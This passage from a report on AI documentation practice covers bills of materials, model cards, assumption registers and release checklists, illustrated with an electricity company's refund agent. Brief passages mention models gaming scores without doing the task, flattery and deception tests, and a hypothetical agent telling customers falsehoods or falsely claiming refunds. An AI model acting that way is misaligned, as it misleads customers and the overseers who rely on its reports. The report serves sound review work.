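*r*(*i*; *c*₁) = *r*(*i*; *c*₂) for all *c*₁ and *c*₂ in *C*.

A test result can support an approval only if the model's name refers to the same configuration from the day of the test until the approval expires. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis checked this for six OpenAI model names by collecting 69,600 observations of a configuration code that OpenAI returns with its models' answers. None of the names was stable enough, including the dated ones that providers offer to customers who want a fixed version. A new code may reflect only a change to the serving software, so it doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour. But a buyer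 who has "pinned" a dated version shouldn't assume that nothing has changed.

One suggested way to detect changes to a provider's model is for the provider to prove cryptographically which configuration it is running. Another is for the customer to send the model a fixed set of questions at intervals and look for changes in its answers. The second method doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but a provider that knew the questions could tune a new version to pass. An electricity company, for example, could start with fifty saved billing disputes, run them through the model every night, and have its contract require notice of changes to the model.

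### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models and datasets. The two widely used formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, whose version 1.7 Ecma International adopted as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

SPDX groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile covers a model's type, field of use, limitations, training methods, data handling, explainability and energy consumption, while separate profiles cover datasets and the software build process. CycloneDX can list software, hardware, models, source code and configurations, along with the outside services a system calls and the data sent to them. CycloneDX's example entry for a model lists the earlier model it derives from, the learning approach, the training dataset, and the kinds of input and output.

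| Component | Place in these formats |
|---|---|
| Base model, fine-tuning data | Dedicated fields |
| Retrieval index | An entry as data |
| Serving software, refund tool, filters, activity monitor, logging | Entries as software, with a name and version |
| System prompt, £200 limit | An entry as configuration, which CISA's guidance treats as optional |
| Training grader | An entry as another model, or a step in the CycloneDX "formulation" field, which describes how someone made a component |
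| Staff who take over, rollback procedure | No dedicated field |

A reviewer who sees an agent's refund tool listed as software learns its version but not that it can move money. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, found that existing bills of materials have no proper fields for a tool's permissions, the actions that need human approval, the reach of an agent's credentials, or whether the logs would let investigators reconstruct an incident. Of the 16 capabilities they scored, ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) covered 1, AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) 1.5, and their own format 14. They chose the capabilities themselves, so their format's high score is weak evidence, but the gaps they identify are real for anyone reviewing an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" with a required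 hash of the system prompt and an optional one of the agent's initial memory, but this is only a concept, with no software to produce it.

Governments have not settled what an AIBOM must contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about fifty elements in seven groups. The list includes hashes for models and datasets and mentions the tools used to label and filter data. Input and output filters appear only as examples of security controls. The group considered adding an agent's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with it differently. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a list of "minimum elements" cannot serve as a minimum when none of them is mandatory, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.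 They would begin with fewer fields, combined with a full SBOM that includes the software connecting an agent to its tools.

### How complete the files are in practice

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman reported what AIBOMs contain for models on Hugging Face, the largest public model-sharing site. They selected the 97,940 of its 2,942,466 public models that had more than 100 downloads, and produced an AIBOM for each with a free generator from OWASP, a software-security organisation. The generator reads a model's public page and fills in a CycloneDX file.

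It also scores the file out of 100. Each of five categories earns its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that are present:

score = *P* × Σ *wₖ* (fields present in category *k* / fields in category *k*).

The factor *P* lowers the score when important fields are missing. The mean was 54.31, and no file scored above 68.7.

| Category | Weight | Mean share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
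| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic identification | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External links | 10 | 68% |

The required fields are mostly facts about the file itself, such as its format and serial number, so a reviewer learns little about the model from a perfect result there. The fields a reviewer most needs were often empty. Only 39% of the files named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nineteen files listed energy consumption. Almost every file had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of these contained more than placeholder text.

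Intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics were missing from all 97,940 files. The tool that generated the files is probably part of the reason, since many model cards on Hugging Face do discuss intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Publishers' habits also matter. Limitations were listed in 49% of the files for models with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% for models with neither.

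The study excludes private models and those available only through a supplier's service, so it can't be used to predict what the electricity company's supplier would provide. But it shows that a valid file can have almost nothing in the fields that matter. The company should ask for specific fields, above all the model's exact version, datasets, limitations and intended use, and should read the entries itself instead of relying on a score.

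## Recording what is known and what is assumed about each component

To judge whether the parts in a bill of materials are good enough, reviewers also need a record of what each one does and how anyone knows. Suppose the supplier of the base model sends the electricity company every entry it asked for, and one reads "follows its instructions reliably". The reviewers can't use this entry until they know whether somebody measured it on the version the company is buying, copied it from an older version's documents, or simply expected it to be true.

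### Datasheets, model cards, FactSheets and system cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that give their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. Its questions fall into seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what uses it suits, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the electricity company's call transcripts would give the years of the calls, how names were removed, who the labellers were and what the company paid them.

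Gebru and colleagues want a team to read all the datasheet questions before it collects any data, while it can still change its plans. They tested drafts with product teams at two large technology companies. People tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues moved those questions into the other sections. Datasheets are still standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit a training dataset to their registry only if it has a datasheet.

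For models, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page document called a model card, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and the card should break its results down by them. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, reported smiles were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall average would have hidden. The electricity company could similarly break down wrong refunds, for example by whether the customer writes in a second language.

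*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a document for the whole service that a customer buys, because one service can contain many models and a system built from safe parts may still be unsafe. The idea comes from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that a product meets a standard, usually based on the manufacturer's own tests. A FactSheet lists the scenarios in which the supplier tested the service and describes how the service may respond in untested ones. Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers would choose flattering metrics and test conditions, so they wanted the industry to standardise both.

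System cards are the long reports that frontier laboratories publish with new models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five frontier models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside organisations and tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the most detail on the system, including the risks of letting the model act as an agent and its tendency to get high scores without doing the intended task. These cards contain far more test evidence than a two-page model card. But the electricity company will run its base model behind its own prompt and filters, so any result that depended on the laboratory's safeguards may not apply.

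A newer paper, *AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026), describes an agent card for healthcare that separates a model's role, its version and the deployment that actually ran. This would help if the electricity company had used one base model as both the agent and the training grader, because the two roles need different evidence even though the supplier's documents for them would be identical.

### Where a claim came from

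Mitchell and colleagues want model cards to disclose developers' assumptions, and Gebru and colleagues hope datasheets will make creators reflect on theirs, but neither set of questions includes one about assumptions. Developers can answer most of the prompts by stating a property without explaining how they know it. For example, they can fill in "primary intended uses" without having tested the model in those uses.

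The smile detector's card has the same gap. It describes the network as "pretrained for face recognition" and then trained further to detect smiles. It gives no version, data or test results for the earlier network, so a reader can't tell what the detector inherited from it. A customer-service agent inherits much more from its base model.

Some prompts do call for evidence. Gebru and colleagues ask how a dataset's creators checked that a sample represents the larger population and how they validated their collection methods. The quantitative section of a model card consists of measurements. But Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. A reviewer should therefore record any claim copied from these documents as assumed.

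### An assumption register

An assumption register has one row for each claim that the approval relies on. The table below shows three entries for the electricity company, set as columns to fit the page. A real register would name the owners.

| Field | Base model | Training grader | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Keeps to its instructions when a customer argues about a bill | Scored correct answers above polite but false ones | Removes other customers' addresses from replies if they are in the standard postal format |
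| Status | Assumed, inherited from the supplier | Assumed, untested | Known |
| Evidence | The supplier's test report for this version | Engineers looked over thirty scores and kept no record | Testers planted an address in each of 600 replies, and the release version removed all 600 |
| Conditions under which the evidence holds | General conversation in English, with no tools and no money at stake | None established | Replies in English, from the filter version whose hash is in the manifest |
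| Owner | Lead engineer for the agent | Engineer who ran the training | Data protection officer |
| Expiry | 29 January 2027, or any change by the supplier | 29 January 2027 | 30 June 2027, or any change to the filter |
| Consequence if false | Customers who persist get refunds the company doesn't owe them, up to £200 at a time | The agent has learned to tell customers pleasant falsehoods about their bills, and no later component checks for them | A stranger receives a customer's address, and the company may have to report a data breach |

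A claim has to be narrow enough for a test to disprove it. "The output filter is robust" is too broad. The entry in the table covers only standard addresses, so addresses in unusual formats need their own row, marked "assumed, untested".

Even a known property has a margin of error. If a filter fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a filter that passes 600 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.5%. If 2,000 replies a month contained another customer's address, the filter could miss about ten of them. The finance director needs to see that figure before signing, and might accept it or ask for more tests.

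For a known property, the expiry date is the day the evidence lapses. For an assumed property, it is a deadline before the spring launch, by which the owner must either test the claim or ask the finance director to accept it in writing. The lead engineer could test the base model by having call-centre staff argue with it over two hundred old billing disputes. The training engineer could give the grader fifty pairs of answers, one curt and correct and the other polite and wrong, and count how often it scores the wrong one higher. If the grader does badly, correcting it won't fix the agent already trained with it, so the company would have to test the agent for the same fault and perhaps retrain it.

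A team could write hundreds of rows for twelve components, and then nobody would read them. One way to keep the register short is to include only claims that, if false, would make the finance director refuse to sign.

### Two precedents from engineering

Developers often don't know where others will use their work. In that situation, *System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems* (Goodwin and Caceres, 2022) recommends rigorously documenting the data, the model, and its suitable and unsuitable uses instead of studying the real system. Engineers who build cars and medical devices have had formal rules for this problem for years.

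ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before it knows which car will contain it. The standard's term for such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to write down what it assumes about the vehicle. For example, the maker of a brake-pedal sensor might assume that the car's computer checks the signal every ten milliseconds and switches to a backup if the signal stops. The supplier's safety case then takes a conditional form:

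if assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *Aₙ* hold in this vehicle, the part meets its safety requirements.

The supplier passes these assumptions of use to the carmaker, usually in a safety manual, and the carmaker checks each one against the real vehicle. If one doesn't hold, the carmaker has to change the car, get the part changed or show that the difference is harmless. The Ariane 5 rocket's engineers reused software from Ariane 4 without rechecking an assumption of this kind.

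A base model is also a part that its maker develops out of context. The electricity company can ask the supplier for a list of its assumptions of use and, if there is none, draft one from the supplier's test reports. The assumptions might be that conversations stay below a certain length, that customers write in English, and that a person approves every payment. The last assumption would be false at the electricity company, where nobody approves the smaller refunds.

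IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, defines "software of unknown provenance" as existing software that was not developed for the device in question or that lacks adequate records of its development. A manufacturer may still use such software. Depending on how much harm the device could do, the manufacturer must identify the exact version, state what the device needs the software to do, specify the equipment it runs on, and check the software maker's published list of faults for any that could endanger a patient. The manufacturer must also plan how to assess updates.

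Under the standard, the manufacturer works out what the device needs from the software and what happens if the software fails, but does not have to reconstruct the missing history. This is a sensible approach to a hosted base model, whose training data the electricity company will probably never see. The parallel is weakest for the list of faults. The maker of an ordinary software library can describe and fix its bugs one by one, but a base model's tendencies vary with the wording of a message, so no supplier could list them all.

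### Why equal test scores do not establish equal properties

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why one good test score can't support many rows of a register. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which they set aside from the same source as the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that all do about equally well on that test.

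In symbols, let *f* be a model, *P* the distribution from which the training data comes, and ℓ a measure of error. The expected error is

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*.

Let *F*\* be the set of models that the procedure could return with nearly the lowest possible *R*. Selecting models by *R* alone doesn't distinguish between the members of *F*\*, so the model the engineers get depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. The members of *F*\* may behave very differently on data that does not come from *P*.

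D'Amour and colleagues tested whether models with equivalent held-out scores also behave alike on more specific tests. They used production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and varied only choices that left the held-out score unchanged, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests on the resulting models, each checking one required behaviour. In all four fields, models with equivalent scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

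The spread between models matters here because it distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and one skin-cancer model relied heavily on the ink. Using the ink improves scores on such photographs, so retraining with a new seed would produce the same fault. With underspecification, the data allows both a good model and a bad one, and which one the engineers get depends on chance.

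Suppose the electricity company runs its further training twice, with different seeds, and both versions handle 94% of the held-out calls correctly. Few callers in the records claimed that a supervisor had already approved a refund. When a customer writes this, one version checks the account and the other accepts the claim without checking. The company can distinguish the versions only by testing how they respond to that claim.

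In the register, the 94% supports only a claim about average performance on calls like the recorded ones. It also applies only to the trained version that was tested. If the company retrains the agent, every row about the agent's behaviour returns to "assumed" until someone repeats the tests, even if the new version also scores 94%.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating each required behaviour explicitly and choosing a stress test that could show the model lacks it. A tester can compare results between groups, such as new and long-standing customers, or change the source of the data, for instance from transcribed speech to typed messages. The tester can also alter one detail of a single message, such as the customer's surname, and check that the decision stays the same.

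The experiments predate today's customer-service agents, so they don't show how much two versions of such an agent would differ. The difference could be small if both start from the same base model. The argument still applies to any model that engineers choose by its score. Running the stress tests on versions trained with two or three different seeds would show the company how large the problem is for its own agent.

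### How complete published documents are

Early studies of Hugging Face found that many models had no model card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covered all 55,280 models on the site in July 2022, of which only 39.62% had a card. In a sample of 378 cards, 93.7% had a section on model details and 52.4% had one on intended use, though many of the latter were empty. Caveats and recommendations appeared in 0.3%.

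*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022 and found training information in 74.3%, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation results in 15.4%. The cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more complete, but only 39% described limitations and fewer than half (47%) included evaluation results.

By December 2025 the picture had improved, at least in the 100 Hugging Face cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined.

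| Category | Share of cards that mention it |
|---|---|
| Architecture, computing requirements, evaluation metrics | Over 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses outside the model's scope | About 60% |
| Interpretability (how to explain the model's outputs) | About 20% |

The samples and methods differ too much to measure the improvement. Many of the cards that mentioned safety did so only superficially. The cards also had 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage, so a reviewer who searches a card for the heading "Intended use" may wrongly conclude that the information is missing.

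Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documents for 50 models out of 100 points. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80, and most providers scored below 60. Across all 50 models, the documents lost 74% of the available points for deception, 62% for hallucination (confident false statements) and 58% for child safety, with each topic worth 4 points per model. Deception and hallucination matter for an agent that might tell a customer it issued a refund when it hadn't.

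The scheme gives only 1 point in 100 to a model's dependencies, so a provider could omit every inherited part and still score 99. The scores are also approximate, because three language models assigned them by majority vote and the paper reports no comparison with human scorers.

Li and Tao used a language model to assess 279 papers on healthcare agents. They found incomplete reporting of architecture in 84.6% of the papers and of governance and safety in 82.8%, compared with 25.8% for evaluation. Because researchers described their tests more fully than the systems they tested, it is hard for readers to know what the results apply to.

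Even a perfect completeness score would not show that the testing was good. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks how many of 28 documentation fields are filled in for each benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The median across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%. The paper gives the score's main limitation as "adequacy not rigor", meaning that a poor test can still be fully documented.

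Their other findings suggest that few published results have been independently checked. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may come from chance or different settings, but readers often can't tell, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

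The warning about completeness scores also applies to the electricity company's register, because a team can fill in every cell by writing "none" under evidence. The summary for the finance director should give the numbers of known and assumed properties and leave out the share of cells that contain text.

### The cost of documentation and how it goes stale

The usual objection is that documents take time to write and soon go out of date. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet always adds work and may expose a company to legal risk by revealing too much. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as static in practice and system cards as resource-intensive to maintain. Mamirov and colleagues add that developers rarely update the documents after major changes to a model.

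Writing the register probably takes less time than testing the components. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models, each card took an experienced author about 40 minutes, but that author was describing work that others had already done. At the electricity company, two hundred arguments with the base model would take days, and filling in the row that records the result would take five minutes. A careful review would need that testing even without a register.

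Software can write some of this documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a tool that writes a model card from the files and papers that accompany a model. Of 48 generated cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the others typically had one wrong section out of 34. Most of the errors contradicted the file the tool cited. About 23% of the errors were plausible but unsupported statements, such as a claim about a model's language skills that the tool had inferred from the model's name.

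Some errors came from the developers' own files. For the speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3, the paper gives 80 audio channels, but the configuration file gives 128. A generator that reported such conflicts would be more useful to reviewers than one that chose one value.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long, detailed cards and used other language models to judge whether the generated text was correct. The unsupported statements are the worst kind of error for a register because they make guesses look like facts. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they see the author's reflection as the main benefit. Software could reasonably fill in versions, licences and dataset names, while a person decides each claim's status and consequence.

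Another approach is to prompt people while they work. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML, an extension to the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, describes what belongs in each and flags empty ones. In a trial with 16 data scientists, three of the eight who used DocML added ethical considerations, and none of the other eight did.

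Bhat and colleagues also planted three errors in the model card they gave each participant. Nobody in either group fixed all three. By my count, the eight people with DocML fixed nine errors in total and the eight without it fixed ten. The trial was small and each session lasted about an hour, but it suggests that prompts can get people to write about neglected subjects without making them check what is already written.

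Expiry dates address that second problem by requiring someone to review old claims. None of these studies tested them, so the case for them is based on reasoning, and a busy owner could defeat them by typing in a later date. The electricity company can prevent this by linking the register to its manifest of hashes. If a component's hash changes, or the date passes without a new test record, the software changes the row's status from "known" to "assumed" and alerts the owner and the finance director. For example, the output filter's row would change on 1 July 2027 unless someone had tested the filter again.

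## Using a checklist and scoring the answers

Software can warn an owner that a claim is out of date only if somebody has entered the claim in the register. A checklist is a fixed set of questions that a team answers before every release. It helps busy people remember what they already know is important. If the electricity company's checklist includes a question about how quickly staff can restore the previous version, the team has to think about rollback before the launch meeting.

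A checklist can also help reviewers find a component they have overlooked, if its author anticipated that kind of component. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google team that discovered a thousand-line file of untested code preparing its model's inputs. But a checklist would have led reviewers to the electricity agent's saved notes only if it had included a question about memory. The company should therefore trace a message through the system first, then use the component list to find what the checklist omits.

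### The ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues drew 28 tests, in four sections of seven, from Google's experience with systems such as the one that predicts ad clicks. In the table, a "feature" is an input that a model uses to make a prediction, such as a customer's average bill.

| Section | The seven tests |
|---|---|
| Features and data | A written schema says what each feature should look like; every feature helps; none costs too much; all obey the project's rules; the data pipeline protects privacy; the team can add features quickly; tests cover the code that creates features |
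| Model development | Colleagues review the model's specification; scores in development predict results in use; the team has tuned the training settings; it knows how much an old model loses in quality; a simpler model does no better; quality holds up for important groups of cases; the team has tested for unfair treatment |
| Infrastructure | Training gives the same model twice; specifications have unit tests; a test runs the whole pipeline; an automatic check can veto a poor model; engineers can follow one example step by step; a new model first gets a small share of traffic (a "canary" release); the team can restore an old version quickly |
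| Monitoring | The team hears about changes in systems it depends on; inputs still match the schema; features have the same values in training and in service; the model is not too old; its numbers stay valid; speed and memory use have not worsened; neither has prediction quality |

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the documented result. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each section can therefore score from 0 to 7, and the final score is the lowest of the four:

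score = min (data, model, infrastructure, monitoring).

| Final score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonable testing, more of which the team could automate |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
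| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

Suppose a company scores 5 for data, 6 for its model, 4 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring, where it has run a single test by hand. Its final score is 0.5, the lowest of the four. The mean is 3.9, which would put the system in the mission-critical band even though the company has almost no way to notice a failure in service.

To raise its final score, this company has to work on monitoring. Running the other six monitoring tests by hand would add 3 points to that section and bring the final score to 3.5. Automating every remaining infrastructure test would leave the final score at 0.5. Breck and colleagues acknowledged the drawback that improving a strong section does not raise the final score, and they did not know whether this would discourage teams.

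The bands can also overstate how much testing is automated. A team that runs all 28 tests by hand gets 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 in every section, which falls in the band for strong automated testing. Anyone relying on a score should check how many of its points came from manual tests.

Taking the minimum of the section scores prevents a high result when a whole section is neglected, but not when a single test or component is. The company with 4 points for infrastructure might have no way to restore an old version. One immature component limits the whole system in the readiness levels of Lavin and colleagues, but a component that none of the 28 tests mentions has no effect on the ML Test Score.

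### What the Google teams had left untested

Breck and colleagues went through the rubric with 36 Google teams in structured interviews. Even at a company with a strong testing culture, no single test was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team realised during its interview that it couldn't tell whether its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". When asked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed after a long pause that it had work to do.

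Breck and colleagues thought that checking whether features have the same values in training and in service was perhaps the most important test, but it was among the least used, even though differences between the two had caused problems for many teams. Many teams did use canary releases, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software had tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it said it would never do another. A company that wants more teams to answer "yes" to a checklist question may therefore make more progress by building a tool for the task than by repeating the question.

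These interviews describe Google in 2017, when most of the systems covered made predictions from tables of features. The questions exposed gaps, and some teams later added tests. Breck and colleagues did not measure whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures.

### Microsoft's checklist and the twelve components

Microsoft's *ML model production checklist*, an undated page of guidance for engineers, has eleven main questions and no score. It is for teams that have trained a model and are considering deploying it. The questions cover whether the model beats a simple baseline, whether the team can learn the correct answers once the model is in use, how the model will fit into other systems, and how the team will monitor incoming data. Microsoft accepts that a team may be unable to tick every item, but advises teams to consider them all.

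The table below matches both lists to the electricity company's twelve components. The matching is lenient, since a question counts even if it covers only part of what a component does.

| Component | ML Test Score | Microsoft's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Quality for important groups of cases | Comparison with a baseline |
| Fine-tuning data | Schema and privacy controls | Where the data came from; whether training and test data match |
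| Training grader | None | None |
| System prompt | None | None |
| Retrieval index | Age of tables that feed the model | Freshness of incoming data |
| Refund tool | None | How other systems use the output; cost of a wrong prediction |
| Input filter | None | None |
| Output filter | None | None |
| Activity monitor | Alerts about quality, though not about payments | Warnings about unusual outputs |
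| Serving software | Canary release | Limits on speed and cost |
| Logging and rollback | Restoring an old version | A fallback when things go wrong |
| Staff who take over | None | Whether there is a human in the loop |

Neither list has a question about the training grader, the system prompt or the two filters. The company could answer all 28 tests and all eleven questions without anyone opening the system prompt. A reviewer might extend the test about model specifications to include the prompt, but only after noticing that the prompt needed review.

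Both lists assume a model that makes predictions. Microsoft's examples include house prices, ice-cream sales and pictures of cats. Breck and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary software testing, so their rubric has nothing on a refund tool, but they stressed that such testing is still necessary. They also acknowledged a gap that now looks more serious. One team had used a simple set of rules to label its training data, and the rubric had no test for those rules. The rules influenced the team's model much as the electricity company's training grader influenced its agent.

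Newer checklists can fill some of the gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes one for people who build or use tests of AI agents. Under this checklist, tests marked by a language model need evidence that the model is accurate, is consistent with itself and agrees with people. The company could check its training grader in the same way. For the other three components, it will have to write its own questions, such as how many honest but angry messages the input filter blocks.

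### Evidence from surgery

Researchers have measured the effects of checklists far more thoroughly in surgery than in machine learning. The best-known study is *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). Between October 2007 and September 2008, eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item list meant to improve communication and consistency of care. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 patients after it, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

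Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after, at 101 hospitals, with about 109,000 patients before and 106,000 after. Their study is the largest of the 13 in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and that of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with a change in the odds between a 20% fall and a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have helped a little, but an effect as large as the one in 2009 is very unlikely.

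Several things could explain the difference. In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that staff had probably not really used the checklist, although hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. The eight hospitals had joined a research project and had support in introducing the list, whereas Ontario's had to meet a reporting requirement. Three months may also have been too short for habits to change. Ontario's patients started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so something other than the checklist could have caused part of the fall.

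Later research on whether surgical checklists reduce complications is inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 6,935 US patients in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Infections across all specialties hardly changed, though, and when researchers test seven specialties separately, one may improve by chance. None of the 13 studies in the later review was randomised. But in a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

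A checklist probably helps when people use it to check their work together, but does little when they complete it for somebody else's records. Leape's explanation is the most important one for the electricity company, because a finance director who sees only that the team answered every question knows no more than Ontario's officials did. The director or a delegated reviewer should sometimes sit in while the team goes through the list.

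### Evidence on AI checklists

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, asked the people who would have to use a checklist what would make it work. Their interviews and design workshops involved 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness work at these companies depended mostly on individuals who cared about it and who risked being seen as troublemakers when they slowed a release. Participants thought a formal checklist would let them raise problems with less personal risk.

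Some practitioners in the 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues feared that a checklist would reduce a complex judgement to a compliance exercise, and one said that any item with a numerical threshold would be easy to game. The researchers therefore used discussion prompts without thresholds and tied them to moments when teams already pause. Participants expected that they would need to adapt the list to their own products. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up, examines how teams do this. The 2020 study explains what practitioners want from a checklist, but it did not test whether using one makes a system fairer.

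Zhu and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a checklist can find faults, having applied theirs to ten popular tests of AI agents. Seven had marking that could misjudge whether an agent had succeeded, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or could not pass even with it. In one test of airline customer service, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were impossible, such as changing a ticket that allowed no changes, and the test counted doing nothing as success. The electricity company could run an agent that returns empty responses through its own tests to check for this fault.

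Experts found these faults using a list they had written themselves, and nobody compared their results with those of experts working without a list. Less motivated users may get much less from a checklist. In the earlier trial of DocML, for instance, prompts got people to write about ethics but did not get them to correct more errors.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied how people answer a compulsory checklist. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the checklists for the papers it accepted in 2025. Authors answered 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and had to explain each "no" on a topic that applied to their paper. In the main track, about 45% of 2,074 such explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), the answers contradicted each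 other. For example, an author might say that the work used no datasets or other research materials and then that the paper documented them.

Counting words is a crude way to judge a reason, since a short one can be better than a long one. The study also can't show whether the research would have been worse without the checklist. It does show that many people fill in a form carelessly when a poor answer has no consequences. Neither this study nor the others measured whether a checklist prevents failures after release, which is what matters most to the electricity company.

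### Signs that a team filled in the checklist for form's sake

"Not applicable" is the easiest way to avoid a question. It made up 31% of the main-track answers that Jinnath and Zhao collected, and the conference's rules did not require a reason for it. The rate was highest for the question about personal or offensive data. Some authors probably had no such data and others may never have looked, but the form records the same answer for both. A checklist should therefore ask for a fact that somebody could check. If the electricity company's checklist asks about the agent's memory, "not applicable" is a poor answer, and a better one is "The release has saved notes switched off, and the manifest includes that setting." That answer stops being true as soon as an engineer switches the notes back on. A second reviewer can then audit a sample of these reasons.

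Answers from the last release can look careful even when they are out of date, because someone wrote them carefully at the time. Reusing an answer is reasonable if the component hasn't changed and the evidence hasn't expired. Otherwise the team should have to write a new one, and the software that updates the register can clear the old answer.

A yes/no question works poorly when reviewers need a number. Microsoft asks, "Is there a human in the loop?" The electricity company could truthfully answer yes even if its staff approved every large refund the agent recommended. A better question is how many of fifty deliberately wrong recommendations the staff rejected. Teams may game numbers, as one participant feared, so the finance director should set the pass mark before the test, and someone outside the project should choose the fifty cases. Open questions still suit matters that nobody can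 measure, such as who might be harmed if the agent misunderstands a customer.

Some teams answer many questions by pointing to the same document. Jinnath and Zhao found 132 main-track checklists with more than four references per distinct section cited, and the sections cited on risks sometimes discussed only technical limits. At the electricity company, this would look like "see supplier's report" in nine boxes. Reviewers should ask for the page and sentence that answer the question, and return the form if there isn't one. Contradictory answers are easier to handle because software can detect them before anybody submits the form.

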